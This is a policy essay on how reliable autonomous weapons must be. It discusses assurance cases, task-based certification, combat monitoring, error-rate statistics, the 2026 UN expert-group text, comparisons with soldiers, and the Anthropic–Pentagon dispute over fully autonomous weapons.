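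The combined evidence does not show that the munition meets the required error rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials show with 95% confidence that it misidentifies fewer than about 1 in 1,000 trucks. If it meets five trucks per mission, the upper bound is about one error in 200 missions, which is five times the allowed rate. The developers would need 15,000 clean trials, and more if refugees brought more trucks. Stronger proofs about the timer would not reduce the number of trials needed.

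Even 15,000 trials would not resolve the doubt about unfamiliar trucks. The developers can look for more evidence, narrow the claim to regions whose vehicles they have tested, or ask an official to accept the remaining risk. A critic might also point out that the main claim covers only vehicles, not a farmer standing next to a real launcher.

Sparrow and colleagues note that the military already relies on arguments of this kind. It accepts explosives after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or even one in ten million, rates too low to establish by testing. But engineers understand the chemistry of an explosive much better than they understand why a network recognises a truck, so the precedent supports using such arguments for autonomous weapons more than it supports claiming equally low failure rates for them.

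### The risk of confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed system-theoretic process analysis, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

The criticism has a military precedent. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed a serious fire hazard that the safety case should have revealed.

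Defenders of assurance cases reply that defeaters force authors to consider how they could be wrong. They can also argue that officials who approve a weapon always rely on some argument, and that a written one is easier for outsiders to criticise. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases" to discourage complacency.

These replies justify keeping the method, but not trusting a manufacturer to apply it alone. An author can list many doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the fatal one. A separate team should therefore look for defeaters, with access to the data and the power to delay approval. In the United States, the halving of the Pentagon's operational test office makes this check harder to provide.

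### Approval task by task

Under task-based certification, a military approves a weapon only for the tasks on which it has proved trustworthy, and adds more tasks as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense compares this to the stages of human training. Where possible, evaluators can use the standards that human operators must meet as a baseline.

An army might first allow the loitering munition only to search and report. It could then let it attack launchers that a person had confirmed, and later let it choose targets by itself over uninhabited land. During the first stage, the software could record what it would have attacked, and analysts could compare those choices with their own. This would provide evidence from real terrain before the software controlled a warhead. But the enemy has less reason to deceive a drone that only takes photographs, so results from the first stage may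 look better than those from the last.

The comparison with licensing a person is also flawed. A driving examiner can assume that a learner who stops for one pedestrian will stop for another in a different coat, but testers of a learned model have to check this. Each approval therefore needs to specify conditions as well as a task, such as "launchers on farmland in summer" instead of "launchers".

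A weapon that keeps learning in use could start to behave in ways its certification did not cover. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting such systems learn but not act on what they have learned until people have examined it.

### Monitoring, reporting and withdrawal

The Department of Defense expects autonomous systems to still need testing after armies start using them. It recommends recording data continuously, collecting users' reports and paying teams to attack the deployed system. Kapusta and colleagues want such continued checks to be a condition of declaring any system acceptable.

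Engineers can make updates easier to check by keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that a change to a display doesn't require new tests of the boundary monitor. This helps less with the classifier, which is safety-critical and likely to change most often.

Monitoring protects people only if armies act on bad results. Suppose an army approved a weapon on the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its attacks would be wrongful, and investigators confirm two wrongful attacks among the first 200. If the claim were true, the chance of two or more would be under 2%. The army should then withdraw the weapon until it understands the cause. It is better to set the threshold for withdrawing a weapon before the war, since a commander who is short of weapons has a strong reason to call both cases exceptional.

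Near misses can give earlier warning, but only if people report them. The United States has had a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976, partly because pilots may hide mistakes when they fear punishment. Drone crews who expect a criminal investigation have the same incentive to hide theirs.

The Department of Defense also suggests plotting major failures, minor failures and incorrect decisions over time to see whether a system is improving. It cautions that most statistical models for this ignore changes in the environment. The error rate may fall when the fighting moves out of the towns, even if the software is no better.

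### What armies can learn in combat

Engineers can detect some faults without knowing what the target was. A log can show that a weapon crossed its boundary, searched for too long or received conflicting readings from two sensors. If the software suddenly flags many more images as unfamiliar, engineers know that conditions have changed.

It is much harder to find out whether the weapon attacked the right things. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks are wrongful. Investigators can confirm half of the 900 correct attacks, because a burned-out launcher is easy to recognise, but only a tenth of the wrongful ones, because the victims are in enemy territory and their cars look like any other wreck. They would therefore confirm 450 correct attacks and 10 wrongful ones, an apparent error rate of 2.2% instead of 10%. The rate would fall to 1% if the army counted the 540 unresolved cases as correct, and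 rise to 55% if it counted them as wrongful. Investigators cannot tell from the records alone where the true rate lies within that range.

Investigating a random sample of attacks would give a fairer estimate, if investigators could reach the sites. Missed targets are even harder to count, because a weapon that flies past a camouflaged launcher often leaves no sign that the launcher was there.

A one-way drone also destroys its camera and records on impact. It can transmit footage and data beforehand, but jamming may block the link, and some drones, like the Russian ones linked to the Zaporizhzhia strike, have no antenna. Storing more detailed records on board would help the makers only if they recovered the wreck, and the enemy could benefit from those records if it reached the wreck first.

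## How robust is robust enough

Suppose a loitering munition is known to hit the wrong vehicle in 1 of every 200 attacks. That error rate alone doesn't settle whether an army may use it. A military lawyer would ask what else the commander could have used, and a defender of autonomous weapons would ask how often soldiers make the same mistake. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ask whether the commander could foresee and limit the weapon's effects. A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another, and none specifies an acceptable error rate.

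### The law of war

The law of war sets no permitted error rate. The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. People, not machines, owe these duties, so a lawyer judges the commander who launched the weapon, given the place, time and information available.

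The answer therefore depends on the alternatives. If the commander could have sent a piloted drone that arrives just as quickly and hits the wrong vehicle only once in 1,000 attacks, using the munition would be hard to justify. If jamming has grounded the piloted drones and the only other option is artillery that would kill more bystanders, the same munition may be the most careful choice. The great advantage of the legal standard is that it can deal with circumstances nobody foresaw when they wrote the law. But to apply it, a commander needs to know roughly how often the weapon errs in those circumstances, and that error rate is often unknown.

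Legal review is supposed to deal with part of this problem before a war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate told the UN expert group that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

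It can also be unclear what reviewers should review. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes networks in which a sensor finds a candidate target, separate software validates it and a separate weapon attacks it. The parts that do each job can change with the circumstances, so a review of one combination may be little help in judging the next.

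### The Pentagon's standard

The American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, comes closest to an official standard of robustness. It requires testers to show that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The system must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

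The directive is right to include the consequences of failure, because developers then get credit for a short flight time or a small search area as well as for a better classifier. It is also right to mention adaptive opponents. But "sufficiently" and "minimize" leave the threshold to the officials who approve the weapon, and outsiders rarely see their reasoning. An official could approve or reject the munition that errs once in 200 attacks without misreading the directive.

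The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post investigation. The government had not published a new version by late September.

### What the UN text gained and lost

The UN expert group adopted its elements of a possible instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the text on the last day, including a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

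The rolling text of December 2025 had no such requirement, so comparing the adopted elements only with that text would hide this deletion. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers complained in January that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) confirms that the language was back by July, but it was later removed again.

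| Subject | Text of December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | No requirement | In the draft by July, deleted on the last day |
| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard" for ethical considerations | Deleted on the last day |
| Human review | A human should assess legal obligations | Delegates deleted a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike |
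| Type of target | Use restricted to "military objects" | Removed by July |

The Post relied on three anonymous sources and documents it had seen. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) reports that the changes came in the final 15 hours. Tan adds that the cameras were off, civil society observers had left, and the American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers. Smaller delegations could not keep up.

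Two public records support this account. The ICRC's paper shows that the words were in the draft. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the adoption, records Austria's delegate complaining about "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that a few delegations made at the last minute. He did not name those delegations, so the attribution to the United States and Russia rests mainly on the Post's sources.

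States had been arguing for days about how strict the reliability requirement should be. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one of these debates, records Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom asking for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. Ukraine wanted to keep both criteria and called them common sense, because any responsible commander wants a reliable weapon. The British delegate pointed out that words such as "predictable" and "traceable" have technical meanings but no distinct legal ones.

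That was a fair reason to define the terms but a weak reason to delete them. Even a vague term like "adequately predictable" would have let other governments ask a state how it had tested its weapon and what it had found.

The December text recommended that evaluation include "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. By the September session, a draft omitted "realistic", and Australia asked to restore it. Mexico argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The United Kingdom doubted that simulations were always necessary, since other evidence might establish how a weapon performs. The British were probably right about a timer or a boundary check, but their argument is weaker for a classifier that will operate among civilians.

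The December text said that states should prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets. Ukraine wanted to change "should" to "must", because it regards reducing bias as one of the precautions the law already requires. Peru suggested replacing "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible". That would have applied the same standard that already governs precautions in attack, which armies and courts have practice interpreting.

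Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting that the adopted elements include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. This is a weaker standard than reliability, because a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable.

The wording on legal review seems to have become stronger. The December text said that states "should" conduct reviews. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must". But she also said for the record that such wording reflects only the obligations each state already has, and that the elements create no new ones.

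The definition changed too. According to EJIL: Talk!, paragraph 25 now describes a system that can find, choose and attack a target by itself, resulting in "loss of life". The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. He also noted that a weapon still meets the definition if people choose a category of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack. That strengthens the case for calling the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia autonomous.

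### Two more years of talks

Supporters of a treaty were willing to start from the weakened text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it left out some of the group's progress. The decision fell to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November.

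Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

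Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate.

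About 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). So for now each government decides how reliable its autonomous weapons have to be, subject to the general law of war.

The American position is a little odd. Tan reports that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble ones the US wanted removed from the UN text. The US may object to committing internationally to a policy it is happy to follow at home, or it may want room to loosen that policy. The revised directive should make it clearer which is right.

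### Comparing the machine with soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons often say the weapons should be judged against human soldiers, not by an absolute standard. Armies already send soldiers into battle knowing that some of them will shoot the wrong people. If a machine made fewer such mistakes in the same task, they argue, forbidding it would be strange, and continuing to send soldiers might even be wrong.

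Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, supported this argument with evidence about how soldiers behave. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants, for example by unnecessarily hitting them or damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin thought a machine wouldn't have to be very good to behave better than these troops.

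The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a related case in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the many critics who object that machines lack human understanding, compassion or judgement are comparing them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. According to decades of psychological research, real soldiers' decisions suffer from bias, fear, anger and exhaustion, especially in combat. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do.

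Heller is right that critics have to compare machines with real soldiers. His reply works less well against people who think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. The late Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, argued that letting a machine make that decision treats the victim as an object to be processed and so violates human dignity. But anyone who accepts this argument has to be willing to lose some lives that a more accurate machine would have saved, which is a serious loss if the machine is much more accurate.

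The comparison also rests on questionable premises, including that anyone knows how often soldiers make mistakes. Arkin's survey measured troops' attitudes and the mistreatment they admitted to, not how often they attacked the wrong target. Armies investigate some wrongful attacks but seldom count the decisions to shoot or hold fire that turned out to be right.

Ramos's mistaken order in Afghanistan shows how hard it would be to count errors. Radio intercepts and his men's reports had agreed on the enemy's position, but the platoon fired at the wrong place. A statistician could record this as one wrong decision, several wrong reports followed by a reasonable decision, or an error in carrying out the order. If the bullets had landed in an empty field, perhaps nobody would have recorded anything. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of similar orders that Ramos and other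 platoon leaders got right.

It's also unclear whether a machine would have done better. Software with the same intercepts and reports might have assigned just as much confidence to the position, since all its sources agreed. A robot with no platoon to protect might have waited for more information, as Arkin would hope, but Ramos's men were already there. The case is good evidence against the imaginary soldier whom Heller criticises, but it is no evidence that a machine would have held fire.

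Even a well-run experiment would have to be large. Let *p*₁ be the soldiers' error rate and *p*₂ the machine's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

decisions from each. If soldiers err once in 100 decisions and the machine once in 200, *n* is about 4,700. Those decisions would have to be independent and realistic, and the researchers would need to know the right answer to every one of them. Researchers could do this with recorded scenes, but real firefights rarely come with an answer key.

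A machine that wrongly attacks fewer civilians than soldiers do on average may still not be robust enough, because it can put some groups at greater risk. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 civilians they encounter, adults and children alike, while a machine wrongly attacks 4 of every 1,000 adults but 20 of every 1,000 children. In a village of 900 adults and 100 children, the soldiers would wrongly attack 10 people on average and the machine 5.6. The machine cuts the total by nearly half but doubles the risk to children, so parents might reasonably object to its use.

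Errors can also cluster in time, since identical weapons can all make the same mistake at once. A hundred wrongful deaths in one night can do more harm than a hundred spread over a year, even though they are no worse for the victims. When the deaths are spread out, the army has a chance to stop after the first few. A hundred wrongful attacks in one night could also kill a hospital's entire staff or widen the war. For a fair comparison, an army should therefore consider the worst plausible night as well as the average one.

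A lower error rate per attack can still mean more wrongful attacks in total if the number of attacks rises. If soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and 1% are wrongful, there are 10 wrongful attacks. If autonomous drones are so cheap that the army carries out 10,000 attacks, and only 0.5% are wrongful, there are 50. Arkin could reply that some of the additional attacks would shorten the war, and perhaps they would, but that is a separate claim about strategy that the error rates don't support.

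Finally, the comparison assumes that error rates measured in one setting carry over to another. Both the machine's and the soldiers' error rates change between settings, and they may change differently. A machine that beats soldiers at recognising tanks in open country may do worse than them in a town where fighters wear civilian clothes. A fair test on one range therefore justifies using the machine only in places that resemble that range.

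The argument for permitting the machine still holds despite these problems if a state makes the comparison task by task, with separate results for the groups at risk. Showing that the machine is *required* is harder, because it would have to beat the best available alternative, which may be a person and a machine working together rather than a tired soldier alone. The duty of precaution supports this standard, since under it commanders must choose among all the means they could feasibly use.

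### A ban on unpredictable weapons

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Applying this standard does not require a human error rate. The UN rolling text contained a narrower version, which prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). In August 2026 the ICRC called this clause essential and argued that the requirements of predictability and reliability helped put it into practice.

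This standard is attractive because it applies before anyone has died. An army that cannot say what its weapon will do in a crowded market may not use it there to find out. The standard also puts the burden of proof on the army that wants to use the weapon, which is the only party able to test it.

But a predictable weapon can still attack the wrong things, like the radar-seeking munition that dives on an airport's radar. Soldiers are often unpredictable too, and nobody treats that as a reason to ban them from combat. The word "sufficiently" also leaves open how much uncertainty is too much, as it does in the Pentagon's directive.

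The ICRC answers some of these objections by also proposing firm limits. It wants to ban weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks on civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would get hold of them.

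The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target while they use it but a civilian object again by the time the weapon arrives, whereas a tank remains a military object. These limits are much easier to check than whether a weapon is "sufficiently predictable", and they would rule out most of the cases in which a target's lawfulness depends on context. They would also rule out lawful autonomous attacks on infantry.

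Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Russia holds that existing law applies fully, that human control ensures compliance, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. The delegate added that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. Turkey similarly holds that human control need not be constant and direct in every phase of a weapon's use.

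This argument has some merit. Existing law bans indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC says that the clause on unforeseeable effects reflects that ban, so a new rule that only repeated it would add little. A specific rule on testing or predictability would add something, because other states could check compliance before an attack, whereas the army that carried out the attack usually judges afterwards which precautions were feasible.

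The appeal to human control also holds only if humans have some control over the weapon. The drones that investigators linked to the Zaporizhzhia strike had no antennas, so nobody could have corrected or recalled them after launch. If Russia regards choosing a gas station as the target before launch as sufficient control, almost any autonomous weapon would meet its standard.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

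In early 2026 Anthropic, which had been providing its Claude models to the Pentagon for classified work, took a position on how reliable autonomous weapons need to be. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the AI systems more reliable. His objection was to the state of the technology and the lack of safeguards, not to such weapons in principle, so better evidence could in theory resolve it.

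Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it should do that month.

Both sides had a reasonable case. A company has no democratic mandate, cannot see most of the intelligence behind an operation and might change its terms in the middle of a war. But an aircraft manufacturer that knows a wing will fail above a certain speed is expected to say so, and an air force would be foolish to overrule it because flying faster is legal. The phrase "all lawful purposes" does not set a standard of reliability, because whether an attack is lawful itself depends partly on whether the commander had good reason to trust the weapon.

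Amodei's statement is more useful as a warning than as evidence. It gave no error rate, test result or threshold. It was about the large general-purpose models of February 2026, which newer ones have overtaken, whereas the software on a small drone is usually a far smaller network trained for one task. Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do, but it also has an interest in protecting its reputation for caution.

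On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These provisional rulings concerned the government's power over a supplier and did not address how reliable a model must be before a weapon may depend on it.

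OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The published terms allow OpenAI's models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The policy they cite is the 2023 directive, which is now under revision. A company that relies on such a clause largely leaves the standard to the government.

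The exception for fully autonomous weapons never covered help with targeting. The Washington Post reported, according to LB.ua, that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The New York Times had described a less direct role, in which Claude worked with other software to identify points of interest. Either way, a person was supposed to make the final decision, so Anthropic's reliability objection did not apply. But people often accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly.

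### Testing as a duty before war

Most of these standards apply when a commander attacks or an official signs an approval. By then it may be too late to collect the evidence. Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic argue in *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons* (2023) that the moral duty begins earlier. They extend just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how one may fight, to how states prepare in peacetime.

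They derive two obligations. Before a state deploys a weapon that uses AI, it must rigorously test the weapon's safety and reliability and review whether it can comply with international law. The state must also develop such weapons in a way that doesn't frighten rivals into deploying their own without enough testing. The second obligation is more original. A state could test its own drones rigorously and still make war more dangerous for civilians if its secrecy and haste led a neighbour to skip the tests.

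On this view, a commander who launches a badly tested weapon may not be the person most at fault. He may have had ten minutes to decide and no better option, while the officials who cut the test programme had years. By the same argument, an army that never ran the tests can't plead ignorance.

Countries under attack could object to Regan and Davidovic's duty. Ukraine could not pause for several years of trials while Russian forces advanced, and an untested drone may be better than none. The duty is most demanding for states at peace, which have time for trials. A state fighting for survival could still match a weapon's use to the evidence, for instance by sending a barely tested weapon against armoured vehicles in empty fields but not into a town.

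Rivals can also exploit a state's restraint. If one side tests for three years and the other for three months, the careful side may face weapons it cannot match. This is a reason to agree on minimum tests with rivals. Such an agreement would be difficult but is conceivable, because no army benefits much from a weapon that attacks the wrong targets. The states in Geneva had a modest version of one in their draft until the last day of the September session.

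Testing alone can't fulfil the duty, because no test programme can sample what an enemy will do after studying the weapon. A state that takes the duty seriously would therefore also have to decide in advance where it will not use the weapon and which combat results would make it stop using it.
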